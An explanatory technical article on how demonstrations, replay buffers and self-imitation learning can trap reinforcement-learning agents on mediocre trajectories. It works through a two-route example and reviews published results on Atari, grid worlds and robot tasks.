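# How Mediocre Trajectories in Demonstration or Replay Data Can Trap a Reinforcement-Learning Agent

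## How copying past episodes can keep an agent from a larger reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a game or a simulated workshop. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The total reward of a trajectory is its return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

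The agent receives rewards only for the actions it tries and is never told which action was right, so its current policy determines what it can learn next. Pursuing an immediate reward can also lower the total reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone with a low battery that earns the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd of users, but the most over the whole mission by leaving them to recharge.

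A maze from *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) has the same conflict. The agent starts between two corridors. One has apples worth 0.05 each near the start, and the other is empty except for a single reward of 1 at its far end. The best policy goes straight for the far reward, but the baseline agents did not reliably learn to walk away from the apples.

The far reward is sparse, which *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) defines as arriving only after a long sequence of specific actions. Random behaviour almost never produces such a sequence. With A possible actions at each of H steps, a learner that usually takes the action it currently rates highest and occasionally a random one needs on the order of A^H samples to find the goal, according to *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022).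 Small rewards along the way cut that number sharply if they lead toward the goal. If they lead elsewhere, as the apples do, the learner again needs exponentially many samples. Every agent therefore has to divide its time between exploitation, repeating actions that already earn reward, and exploration, trying actions that might earn more.

Since a first success is so hard to get, it makes sense to keep it. A replay buffer stores past experience from which the agent draws its training examples. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded by a person or another policy. Both can work very well. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a block to a point in the air. Random movements rarely grasp a block, and a strong method without demonstrations failed every time, but the arm learned the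 task with 100 human demonstrations. Stored trajectories cause trouble when they are like those in the apple example.

### How stored data steers a policy

The mildest way stored data influences an agent is by making up a share of its training examples. Neural networks train on small batches of examples, and a designer decides where the examples come from. For each batch, Nair and colleagues drew 1,024 examples from the agent's own buffer and 128 from a separate store of demonstrations, so one example in nine was a demonstration. In *XQCfD* (2026), an agent for robot manipulation, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues fill half of every batch with demonstrations. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system for language-model agents, making half of the attempts experience-guided gave better long-term results than a larger share. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) keeps the demonstrations in the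 buffer permanently, while new episodes from the agent replace its older ones once the buffer is full. Stored examples provide information about what followed an action but don't by themselves make the agent copy it. The network's estimates of future return therefore become good along the stored routes and remain guesswork elsewhere.

An added imitation loss, which training minimizes, is more direct. Nair and colleagues used the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's action in the same state. They warn that applying this loss unmodified ties the policy to the demonstrations and keeps it from improving much beyond them. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations instead uses a loss that pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above that of every other action. Self-imitation applies a similar loss to the agent's own best episodes.

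Designers can also constrain the policy to stay near the data. Palenicek and colleagues first train a policy to copy the demonstrations, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the agent maximises its estimated return minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities have moved from the copied ones. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset use the same technique. In states that no demonstration covers, however, a standard network's copied policy is arbitrary, and the penalty can hold the agent to poor actions where random exploration would do better. Lowering α lets the agent move away from those actions, but it also lets training erase the copied skill. Palenicek and colleagues therefore use a network whose policy becomes uniformly random away from the data.

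### Two routes, worked through

Suppose an agent begins each episode by choosing one of two routes. Route A always gives a reward of 1. Route B gives a reward of 10, but only after a long series of moves that a random attempt completes once in 1,000 tries, about the odds of guessing ten left-or-right turns in a row.

At first the agent picks the two routes equally often. In 100 episodes it tries B about 50 times, and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. So in roughly 19 runs out of 20, the buffer holds about 50 trajectories with a return of 1, about 50 with a return of 0, and none with a higher return. Any rule that selects the best of these for copying will select A.

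Suppose copying reduces the agent's chance of choosing B from 50% to 1%. The probability that an episode delivers the first success on B then falls from 0.5 × 0.001 to 0.01 × 0.001, and the expected wait rises from 2,000 episodes to 100,000. The next 10,000 episodes will contain about 100 attempts at B, with a less than 10% chance that any of them succeeds, and about 9,900 more trips down A, all of which go into the buffer to be copied. In *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards*, Guo, Choi and colleagues (2019) describe the general problem that an agent that over-exploits its past successes settles into short-sighted behaviour. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) raises the same concern about a maze with a second, much smaller goal in the opposite direction.

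Copying is only part of the cause. At this stage, choosing B returns 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 on average and choosing A returns 1, so any learner that goes by average returns will prefer A, with or without a buffer.

The gradient bandit algorithm is one of the simplest examples. It keeps one number per action, turns the numbers into probabilities, and after each try adjusts them in proportion to the reward. *Small steps no more* (2025) gives the expected change in the number for the higher-reward of two actions as the learning rate times q(1 − q)Δ, where q is the current probability of that action and Δ is the difference in average reward. For the two routes, q is one half and Δ is 0.99, so the number for A is expected to rise by about 0.25 times the learning rate per episode. The paper also proves that the probability of the higher-reward action goes to 1 for any constant learning rate.

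That theorem is reassuring in the setting it covers, where each action has a fixed average reward. Route B's average is not fixed. It is 0.01 because the agent does not know the way, and it would climb toward 10 with practice. B overtakes A once the agent succeeds more than one time in ten. Until then, correct estimates of the two averages favour A, so the learner has little reason to practise B.

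Copying then adds its own push. Take an imitation loss on stored A trajectories, with the same weight as the reward objective. It contributes 1 − q, which is 0.5 at the start, so the total push toward A is about 0.75 and the drift is three times as fast. It also moves the point of return. With p for the success rate on B, the combined push toward A is

(1 − q) × [q(1 − 10p) + 1].

When q is near 1, this turns negative only once p exceeds about 0.2, compared with 0.1 without the imitation loss. In this example, copying triples the speed at which the agent initially shifts toward A and doubles the skill on B it needs before training moves it away from A.

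How firmly an agent locks in also depends on the learning rule, and some rules can lock it into a poor action without any stored data. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues gave a learner two actions that always paid 1 and 0. The learner used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps on unlikely actions, and subtracted a baseline of −1 from each reward before the update. This turned a reward of 0 into +1, so even the worthless action became more likely each time the learner tried it. In 100 runs of 200 steps, between 5% and 22% got stuck on that action, depending on the step size. Chung and colleagues call such behaviour committal and attribute it to a vicious circle in which a bad update gives a worse policy, which then gives worse data. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that under a committal rule,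 repeating one action t times shrinks the probability of all other actions exponentially in t. Under the plain gradient rule, that probability cannot shrink faster than 1/t, so the agent has more chance to try something else.

A replay buffer completes the same circle by another path, since a policy that mostly takes A fills the buffer that trains it.

### Never found, or found and outweighed

So far the agent has never reached the end of B. This is a discovery failure, in which the better trajectory never enters the data because copying has made it too unlikely to be tried. A weighting failure can occur even after the agent succeeds on B, when the better trajectory is in the data but the many mediocre ones outweigh it in training. If a buffer holds 10,000 successful trajectories, of which 9,990 went down A and 10 went down B, a policy that copies them all equally will choose B 0.1% of the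 time. Weighting each trajectory by its return raises this only to about 1%, because B's total weight is then 100 against A's 9,990. For the policy to choose both routes equally often, each B trajectory would have to count 999 times as much as an A trajectory.

A constraint can produce much the same result even when the agent knows what B is worth. The objective in XQCfD has an exact solution, which multiplies each action's copied probability by e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated return, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the copied policy chooses B 1% of the time, and the agent has correctly learned that A returns 1 and B now returns 10. The new policy chooses B almost 99% of the time with α = 1, but less than 6% of the time with α = 5.

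*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) makes a similar distinction using the example of a person learning to build houses, who may never find a good design or may find one and be unable to build it again. To tell which problem a trained agent has, Berseth compares the average return of the learned policy with the average return of the best 5% of episodes the agent produced. A small difference means the agent has learned about as much as its experience allows, so it needs better experience. A large difference means the agent produced good episodes but the policy failed to learn from them.

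In Berseth's experiments, the best experience was typically two to three times better than the learned policy. One of the hard cases was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards that is the usual example of an exploration problem. A standard deep Q-learning agent had an average return near zero in that game but kept producing episodes that scored far higher. The difference was small on HalfCheetah, an easy simulated running task.

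Some of that gap is luck, since the top 5% of any varied set of episodes will beat its average. Berseth therefore also ran games without randomness, where replaying the best action sequence always reproduces its score, and the learned policy fell short there too. More training did not close the gap. The measure cannot identify the cause, because it reflects every reason a network might fail to learn from its own good episodes, including instabilities in neural-network training unrelated to mediocre data. It is decent evidence that agents often find good behavior without learning it, but weaker evidence that this usually happens because mediocre episodes outweigh good ones.

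The distinction matters because giving B trajectories more weight does nothing for an agent that has none. That agent needs more or better attempts at B. Returning to an even choice of routes cuts the expected wait from 100,000 episodes to 2,000, and Chung and colleagues prove that, in simple one-step problems, a learner converges on the best action if it keeps every action's probability high enough. Directed exploration can do far better than an even choice. In the main example of *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), short-sighted exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes, while a method that plans its exploration over many steps is expected to learn the best policy within 2N. For N = 10, that is roughly 1,000 episodes against 20. A single demonstration of B would also be enough, if someone can supply one.

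An agent with ten B trajectories already in its buffer instead needs less weight on the A trajectories or a looser constraint. More exploration may add more good episodes that it fails to learn from. Berseth tested this by adding an exploration bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar states. Returns rose, but the gap between the best episodes and the learned policy also grew.

All of this assumes that the agent will face the choice again. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas et al., 2026) builds its method on the observation that exploration has no value without retries. In one of its examples, only one of two actions gives a reward of 1, and the agent is 75% confident that it is the right-hand one. With one try, the agent should take the right-hand action, but if it gets two tries and keeps the better result, its best policy takes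 the left-hand action a quarter of the time.

If we generously assume that one success on B teaches the agent the route for good, an attempt at B gives up a certain reward of 1 for a one-in-1,000 chance of 10 now and 9 extra in every later episode. Trying B and taking A have the same expected total reward when 111 episodes remain, counting the present one. With fewer left, A is the right choice and copying it does no harm. But agents in training often face the same start many thousands of times, and a policy that settled on A after the first 100 episodes then earns 9 less than it could in nearly every later episode.

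## Self-imitation learning, where replaying good episodes helps and where it gets stuck

*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard way for an agent to copy its own best episodes. Oh and colleagues hypothesized that exploiting past successes can lead to exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, picking up a key earns a small reward, and opening a door with it earns another. An agent that fetches the key in every episode has many more chances to reach the door while holding it. But Oh and colleagues also warned that copying past successes can hurt when small rewards near the start do not lead toward larger ones.

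### The loss and the argument for it

Oh and colleagues add self-imitation to an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy π together with a value estimate V(s), a prediction of the return the agent will get from state s onward. Their base algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), learns from fresh experience and then throws it away. The self-imitating agent keeps it. When an episode ends, the agent stores every state s and action a along with R, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. It then trains on the stored steps with two extra losses:

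policy loss = −log π(a|s) × (R − V(s))₊

value loss = ½ × ((R − V(s))₊)²

The subscript plus turns negative numbers into zero. The excess, R − V(s), is how much better the old episode went than the agent now expects to do from that state. If the excess is positive, the policy loss makes the old action more likely, in proportion to the excess, and the value loss raises V(s) toward R. If it is zero or negative, the step has no effect on training, so the agent avoids such steps by sampling from the buffer with probability proportional to the excess.

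Most of the training data under this scheme is replayed. In the Atari experiments, each round of ordinary A2C training used 80 fresh steps, five from each of 16 copies of the game. Four self-imitation updates followed, each on 512 stored steps, so the agent trained on about 26 replayed steps for every fresh one.

The justification for the loss starts from Q*(s, a), the average return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. No policy can beat the best one on average, so the average return of any past policy after taking a in s is at most Q*(s, a). In a deterministic environment, a single return R also gives a lower bound on Q*(s, a), because the agent could get R again by repeating the same moves. An estimate below R is therefore too low, and raising it corrects the error. A return below the estimate shows only that an old policy did worse than it might have,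 so the method ignores it. The full derivation includes a bonus for policies that keep their actions varied, and arrives at the self-imitation loss as the weight of that bonus goes to zero.

The assumption of a deterministic environment matters. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 10 once in 100 tries and otherwise nothing. The second action averages only 0.1, but once a lucky win goes into the buffer with R = 10, the loss pulls the policy toward it. Tang (2020), in *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning*, points out that the bound holds for expected returns, and that replacing them with a single sampled return introduces a bias, especially when the returns vary a lot.

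Ferret, Pietquin and Geist (2021) measured some of this effect in *Self-Imitation Advantage Learning*. They adapted self-imitation to agents that learn action values and tested it on Atari games with and without "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. Their method's median gain over a similar algorithm without self-imitation was about 12% without sticky actions and 6.7% with them, so randomness removed roughly half the benefit.

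Even in a deterministic environment, the bound applies to only one action at a time. In the earlier example, a return of 1 on route A proves that A is worth at least 1 but doesn't establish what B is worth. However, the probabilities of choosing A and B add up to 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely.

### What happens when the value estimate catches up

As the agent in that example comes to prefer A, its value estimate at the start rises toward A's return of 1, so the excess of an A episode shrinks. The table shows this excess and the resulting push on the number that determines A's probability. The push equals the excess times the chance of not choosing A.

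| Chance of choosing A | V at the start | Excess of an A episode | Push toward A | Excess of a B success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 9.01 |

By the time the agent chooses A 99% of the time, self-imitation has almost no effect on the policy. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2026) describes this fading as useful, since replay no longer interferes once the agent does as well as its stored episodes. Self-imitation also interferes less than the fixed imitation loss of the previous section, which delayed the agent's return to B. Here the excess of an A episode reaches zero as soon as the agent succeeds on B one time in ten, which is also when B becomes the better choice.

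Nothing pushes the policy toward B either. Failed attempts at B have a return of 0, which is below the estimate, so self-imitation ignores them and A2C's own loss makes B even less likely. A2C also includes a small reward for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's actions are, with a weight of 0.01 in the Atari runs. But with a difference in average reward of 0.99, the policy that best balances reward and entropy at that weight would choose B with a probability of about e^(−99), which is effectively zero. In language-model agents, *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) likewise links self-imitation to a collapse of entropy.

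If the agent does succeed on B, self-imitation learning gives that success a large weight. For example, the buffer might hold 9,990 A trajectories and one B success, with an agent that chooses A 99% of the time. The excess affects both how often a trajectory is sampled and how much it contributes to the loss, so each trajectory's weight is proportional to the square of its excess. The A trajectories have a combined weight of about 9,990 × 0.01², or 1, while the B success has a weight of about 81. In practice, Oh and colleagues sample in proportion to the excess raised to the power 0.6, which reduces this gap, but the B success would still outweigh all the A trajectories combined by about five to one. By contrast, weighting trajectories by their plain return gave ten B successes only about 1% of the total weight.

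Self-imitation works well when an agent has found good episodes but gives them too little weight in training, though it doesn't help an agent that has yet to find any. Even when it works, the agent has limited time to learn from a success, because the Atari buffer held only 100,000 steps out of a run of 50 million. If the buffer dropped its oldest entries first, as replay buffers usually do, a rare success would stay in it for 0.2% of the run, and the agent would have to learn to repeat it in that time.

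### The Key-Door-Treasure grid worlds

Oh and colleagues tested when self-imitation helps and when it gets stuck in two small grid worlds. In one, Key-Door-Treasure, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and collect the treasure behind it. Plain A2C tended to get stuck for a long time on a policy that only opened the door. With self-imitation, the agent learned to open the door reliably after doing so once by accident. This gave it many more chances to reach the treasure, and it soon learned the best policy.

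They also tried an exploration bonus of β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for a square visited 10,000 times is a hundredth of the bonus for a new square. The bonus made A2C learn faster, but the two self-imitation agents, one with the bonus and one without, learned fastest. In this world every reward is a step toward the next, so copying a mediocre episode brings the agent closer to a good one.

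Apple-Key-Door-Treasure adds two apples near the start, worth 1 each, and a time limit of 50 steps. The best policy collects everything, but many agents learned to take just the apples. Only the agent with both self-imitation and the exploration bonus consistently learned the best policy.

Neither the bonus nor self-imitation was enough alone. The bonus makes the agent more likely to reach the treasure, and self-imitation lets it learn from the few episodes in which it does. Without the bonus, the buffer contains apple episodes, and their excess return fades as the agent gets good at collecting apples. An agent with only the bonus may reach the treasure now and then but does not reliably learn to repeat it.

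This is decent evidence that self-imitation needs something else to escape a distractor, though it comes from a tiny world where counting visits is easy. The apples are also a milder distractor than route A, because the agent can take them and still reach the treasure. They probably hurt by using up steps and by raising the value estimate, so that an episode in which the agent goes for the key and runs out of time looks worse than expected.

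Ferret and colleagues use Key-Door-Treasure to illustrate a further weakness, which they call stale returns. Early in training, the agent often picks up the key but never reaches the treasure, so it stores those steps with a return of zero. Later it can reach the treasure, but the stored return is still zero. Because this is far below what the agent would now get from the same position, self-imitation no longer reinforces picking up the key. Ferret and colleagues replaced the stored return with the current estimate of the action's value whenever that estimate was higher. On hard-exploration games, the median improvement over a more direct adaptation of self-imitation was 45% with one base algorithm and 22% with another. Their version also learns from disappointing episodes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stale returns.

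Tang instead keeps only the first n rewards after a stored step and adds the current estimate of the return that follows. The resulting lower bound rises as the policy improves, whereas the original bound stays fixed at the old episode's return. Neither bound helps an agent that has never reached the treasure, because its estimates are as low as its returns.

### The Atari results of 2018

Oh and colleagues then ran the method on Atari games, including seven that researchers usually used to test exploration methods. It used no exploration bonus, but on six of the seven it did better than each of the three agents they compared it with, which used count-based bonuses.

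| Game | Self-imitation | Best of the three bonus agents |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,500 | 273 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 |
| Hero | 33,069 | 28,000 |
| Private Eye | 8,684 | 200 |
| Gravitar | 2,722 | 1,600 |
| Frostbite | 6,439 | 5,214 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,400 |

Later agents have passed several of these scores, but the results still help show when self-imitation works. In Montezuma's Revenge, plain A2C's best episodes showed that it often picked up the key, but its average score stayed near zero because it did not learn to do so regularly. Self-imitation closed much of this gap between best and average episodes, the same gap Berseth measured. The key is also a true stepping stone, since the agent needs it to open the door.

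In Venture, by contrast, the self-imitating agent never received a positive reward during training, so its buffer held nothing worth copying. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* describes the same problem for a robot in a maze, where every stored trajectory has a return of zero and gives no useful signal until the robot first reaches the goal.

Results from Ferret and colleagues support this reading of Venture. Their base agent, a deep Q-network, averaged 35 points, so it must have scored occasionally. Adding their form of self-imitation raised the average to 989. Part of the gain came from a companion technique that reached 371 by itself, but the rest suggests that even rare successes are enough for self-imitation to work.

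Over a wider set of 49 games, self-imitation did better than A2C in 35, the same in six and worse in eight. The median score, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 96% to 139%. Self-imitation also did better in 11 of 14 games that researchers class as hard to explore.

These results depend on the settings. In their *Supplementary Material*, Oh and colleagues report that the agent scored 1,100 on Montezuma's Revenge in the 49-game run, instead of 2,500. The only difference they list is that the 49-game run used a stronger correction for biased sampling, which reduces the influence of steps that the agent draws from the buffer more often than uniform sampling would. The stronger correction put less emphasis on the rare best episodes, which probably lowered the score in this game.

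With self-imitation, the agent often learned faster at first, but on a few games it then got stuck at a mediocre policy. These included James Bond (311 points against 399 for plain A2C) and Star Gunner (31,309 against 57,372). Oh and colleagues blame excessive exploitation early in training. They found that making fewer self-imitation updates per round, or giving the self-imitation loss a smaller weight later in training, fixed the problem and even improved performance on such games. They give no scores for these runs, and their table uses a single setting for all 49 games.

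If the loss had faded to nothing by the time the agent got stuck, reducing its weight later would have changed very little. That repair worked, so the loss probably had not faded, most likely because the returns kept varying. Suppose a policy gets a return of 0 in half of its episodes and 2 in the other half. Its value estimate settles at 1, but every episode with a return of 2 still exceeds that estimate by 1, so the agent keeps copying what it did in its luckier episodes, however long it trains. The two-route example had no such variation, since route A always gave a return of exactly 1.

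An agent can get stuck under self-imitation in two ways. If the mediocre behaviour has a steady return, the push from imitation fades and leaves the agent where it is. If the return is noisy, the push persists and can hold the agent near its old behaviour, counteracting the improvement from A2C's own loss. Reducing the imitation weight helps with noisy returns but does little with steady ones.

Storing good episodes is not enough by itself. Oh and colleagues trained an agent with the same buffer and the same preference for high-excess steps, but added a standard correction that weights each stored step by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The agent's median score was 47% of human performance, half that of plain A2C. If the old policy chose B half the time and the new one chooses it 1% of the time, the correction cuts the weight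 of a B success to a fiftieth, just when the agent most needs to learn from it. Self-imitation has no such correction, so a good old episode doesn't lose weight as the policy becomes less likely to repeat it. The same is true of a mediocre old episode whose return still exceeds the value estimate.

### Dense rewards and the choice of what to copy

The benefit is smaller when rewards arrive at every step. Oh and colleagues added self-imitation to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and it helped on three of six simulated robot-movement tasks. When they delivered the rewards only every 20 steps, the gap between the agents with and without self-imitation grew. They argue that with dense rewards an agent rarely has an episode that is much better than its usual ones, so it has little to gain from copying.

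Rewards for partial progress, called dense rewards, can also give a poor episode a high return. Jia and Chen tested self-imitation on 15 grid-world tasks with sparse rewards and 15 robot-arm tasks with dense rewards. It helped in the grid worlds but was weaker on the arm tasks, where a robot can build up a high return by lingering near a half-finished solution. An agent that keeps its five highest-return episodes for each starting arrangement may therefore store slow successes or failures.

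Jia and Chen's method instead stores the fastest successful episodes, gives the agent a target time based on them, and weights faster episodes more heavily. It reached a training success rate of 95% on the arm tasks, compared with 89% without the extra weighting. This problem is partly different from the two routes, since the lingering episode may really have the higher return, and the problem is then the reward. They state that the method does not solve initial exploration, since it only helps once the agent has succeeded.

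In *Repetition as Reinforcement*, Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2026) had an agent immediately repeat the action sequence of any record-setting episode for a fixed number of episodes. Across eight simulated tasks, three repeats worked best, increasing the area under the learning curve by 10.7% over no repeats, and the benefit declined with more. The best number for individual tasks ranged from one to five. The researchers think too much repetition leaves the agent with too narrow a range of states to learn from. Ordinary self-imitation sometimes did worse than its baseline in their runs, which they attribute to the agent reinforcing suboptimal trajectories before it had explored enough. None of the eight tasks was built around a distractor reward, so this remains their interpretation.

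### Match or Replay: a fixed mix of old and new episodes

*Match or Replay* (Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal, 2026) lets the designer directly control the share of imitation. The agent uses PPO and one of two strategies, depending on the rewards.

The Match strategy is for dense rewards. The agent stores only its best episode so far and uses it for comparison, not as training data. It scores each state in a new episode by how closely it resembles the states in the stored one, using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of states into the other with the least total change. In some training batches the agent favours states with high scores, and in the rest it samples evenly.

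The Replay strategy is for sparse rewards. The agent keeps its ten best trajectories. In each round of training, it replays one of them with probability ε, training on it as though the current policy had just produced it, and otherwise plays a new episode. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces some bias, but they found training stable in practice. (Their pseudocode reverses the meaning of ε, but they define it as the probability of replay when describing the experiments.) In most of their mazes, ε was 0.3.

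Match did better than both plain PPO and PPO with the self-imitation of Oh and colleagues on all ten simulated movement tasks. Replay did better than every baseline on a set of two-dimensional mazes with changing goals. It also beat PPO in five arenas of the Animal-AI Olympics, a three-dimensional environment where the agent sees only what is in front of it and gets a single reward for reaching the goal. PPO reached the goal in some of these arenas, but later updates overwrote what it had learned. When Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the original self-imitation method to the arenas, it did worse than plain PPO.

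They also varied ε, and the best values on the movement tasks were between 0.1 and 0.3. Heavier imitation gave worse final policies, except on simple tasks such as driving a car up a hill, where the setting hardly mattered. This agrees with the James Bond and Star Gunner results and the repetition experiment, which also suggest that some copying helps but a lot of it hurts.

None of these tests includes a distractor reward. Each Animal-AI arena has only one source of reward, so any trajectory in the buffer with a positive return is a full success, and copying it cannot lead the agent away from anything better. The mazes move the goal around but do not pair a small nearby reward with a large distant one. The results are good evidence that replay stops an agent from forgetting a success, but almost no evidence about whether replay traps an agent on a mediocre trajectory.

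In the two-route example, the ten trajectories stored after 100 episodes would almost certainly all be trips down A, and so would nearly every fresh episode once the policy had settled on A. Keeping 70% of the rounds fresh would keep new data coming in but wouldn't make it more varied. The first success on B would enter the buffer because it has the highest return, though, and ten successes would push out every A trajectory. So Replay, like the original method, should handle a weighting failure well but not fix a discovery failure. Guo and colleagues proposed a buffer that deliberately keeps varied trajectories, which changes what the agent tries as well as what it stores.

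Chaudhary and colleagues combined their method with an exploration bonus on three Atari games. The bonus was random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The agent earns extra reward where the prediction is poor, a sign that the state is unfamiliar. The buffer ranked episodes by game score alone, so the agent did not imitate episodes merely for being novel. The combination scored 4,363 on Gravitar, compared with a published 3,906 for the bonus alone, and 3,589 compared with 3,282 on Solaris, but on Venture it scored 1,813 compared with 1,859. These differences are modest, and the baseline scores come from another group's runs. The self-imitating agent of 2018 scored nothing on Venture, so the combination's score there came from the bonus.

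In experiments by Ferret and colleagues, the combination made a larger difference in Montezuma's Revenge. Their base agent's final score was 0, compared with 161 when they added the same bonus and 833 when they added self-imitation. With both, plus a change that carries reward information back three steps at a time, the agent reached 5,180.

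## A maze with a small reward nearby and a large one behind a wall

*Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018), by Tanmay Gangwani, Qiang Liu and Jian Peng, tests self-imitation in a custom maze with a distractor reward, which the tests of Match and Replay lacked. A red region near the start gives the agent 1 point per step, and a green region on the other side of a wall gives 10. The researchers trained eight separate agents to imitate their own best episodes, and the agents settled in the red region. The same method had raised scores more than tenfold on some simulated robots.

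### Rewarding an agent for going where its best episodes went

Oh and colleagues use a loss that makes individual stored actions more likely. Gangwani, Liu and Peng instead reward the agent for visiting the same states, and taking the same actions there, as in its ten best trajectories so far. A new trajectory replaces the one with the lowest return if its own return is higher.

A second network, the discriminator, turns resemblance into a reward. It is trained on state-action pairs from the memory and from the agent's latest episodes to estimate the probability D that a given pair came from the latest episodes. The agent's imitation reward for each step is −log D. If a pair is equally common in both sources, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If it is nine times as common in the memory, D is 0.1 and the reward is 2.3. If it is nine times as common in the latest episodes, D is 0.9 and the reward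 is 0.1. The agent therefore gets the largest reward for steps that appear in its best episodes but that it now rarely takes.

Maximizing this reward reduces the difference between the distributions of the agent's visits and the memory's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The technique comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the memory holds an expert's demonstrations. Guo, Oh and colleagues independently developed the same method in *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018).

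The agent estimates two future returns for each action, Q_true from the environment's rewards and Q_imitation from the discriminator's. It then trains with PPO on a mixture of the two:

(1 − ν) × Q_true + ν × Q_imitation

With ν = 0 this is ordinary PPO. Gangwani, Liu and Peng mostly used ν = 0.8. With ν = 1 the true reward affects training only by determining which trajectories enter the memory.

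### Where matching works

The method helps most when rewards are delayed. Gangwani, Liu and Peng used standard simulated robot tasks, which normally give a reward at every step, and instead gave the whole episode's reward at the last step. This makes it hard for PPO to determine which of up to 1,000 actions earned the reward, whereas the discriminator provides a signal at every step. The table shows average scores over five runs of five million steps each.

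| Task | PPO, reward at the end | Imitation, reward at the end | PPO, reward at every step | Imitation, reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 252 | 2,996 | 3,401 | 3,263 |
| Humanoid | 532 | 3,602 | 4,149 | 3,339 |
| Hopper | 354 | 2,618 | 2,252 | 2,700 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 173 | 68 | 106 |
| Half-Cheetah | −1,572 | 3,686 | 2,422 | 4,878 |

On Walker, imitation with a single reward at the end did almost as well as PPO with a reward at every step. Part of the gain may come from longer episodes. The imitation reward, −log D, is never negative, so it also encourages the agent to keep an episode going, which helps robots whose episodes end when they fall. But Half-Cheetah's episodes don't end in a fall, and its score also improved enormously.

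The score depended heavily on the weight ν. On Humanoid, the agent scored 395 with ν = 0.2, 810 with 0.5, 3,602 with 0.8 and 3,891 with 1, so it did best when it used the late reward only to rank trajectories. Oh and colleagues' loss, which had helped when rewards came every 20 steps, scored 257 on Walker with one reward at the end, about the same as plain PPO. Gangwani, Liu and Peng attribute this to the loss's reliance on the stored return, which gives little information about which steps earned it. They used different training settings for their method and this loss, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is very large.

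The results are mixed when rewards come at every step. PPO did better on Walker and Humanoid. Chaudhary and colleagues later ran the method as a baseline on tasks of this kind, and it did worse than their own method on most of them but was competitive on Walker and Humanoid.

Copying past episodes can also get an agent out of a mediocre policy. Guo, Oh and colleagues built a flat world with objects worth 5 and 10 points, distractors worth −5 and a penalty for moving fast. PPO soon settled on collecting one of the 10-point objects. With imitation added, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended up collecting two. Its early best episodes had passed through an area with several good objects and some distractors, and by imitating them it kept returning there until it found routes around the distractors. Guo, Oh and colleagues suspect that the true reward had discouraged PPO from going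 near the distractors. The final policy was still not the best one, but the mediocre episodes in this case contained parts of a better solution.

Gangwani, Liu and Peng found that memory size had no consistent effect. On Humanoid, the agent scored 2,861 with one stored trajectory, 3,602 with ten, 2,667 with 25 and 4,159 with 50. Guo, Oh and colleagues, however, found a trade-off on Walker, where memories of 500 and 5,000 steps both performed poorly. A larger memory holds more examples, but their average return is lower.

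### Where the memory fills with the wrong episodes

According to Gangwani, Liu and Peng, the method fails when the agent has never reached a reward, when trips to a smaller, nearer goal fill the memory, or when the memory stores lucky episodes that look like the result of good choices. These problems are familiar from other forms of self-imitation.

The two-route example shows how strongly a smaller goal can pull the agent. Suppose the discriminator is perfect, each route counts as a single step, and all ten stored trajectories went down A. An agent that chooses A 99% of the time earns an imitation reward of about 0.70 for A and nothing for B. The loss of Oh and colleagues pushes the agent toward A less as it learns to expect A's return. Here, A's reward stays at least 0.69 above B's, however long the agent trains.

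One success on B changes this quickly. It replaces one of the ten trajectories, so B makes up 10% of the memory but 1% of the agent's choices. Going down B now earns 2.4, and going down A earns about 0.65. With ν = 0.8, this is enough to raise the agent's use of B to roughly one episode in fifteen, even if it still almost never completes the route. The agent also earns imitation reward for each correct move, which should make a second success much easier. So this method, too, handles weighting failures well but discovery failures badly.

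The maze is a case of discovery failure. Episodes last 250 steps, so an agent can earn at most 250 points in the red region. A trajectory with 26 steps in the green region would outscore that and rank first in the memory. The agents stayed in the red region because they rarely got around the wall, and the stored trajectories did not encourage them to try.

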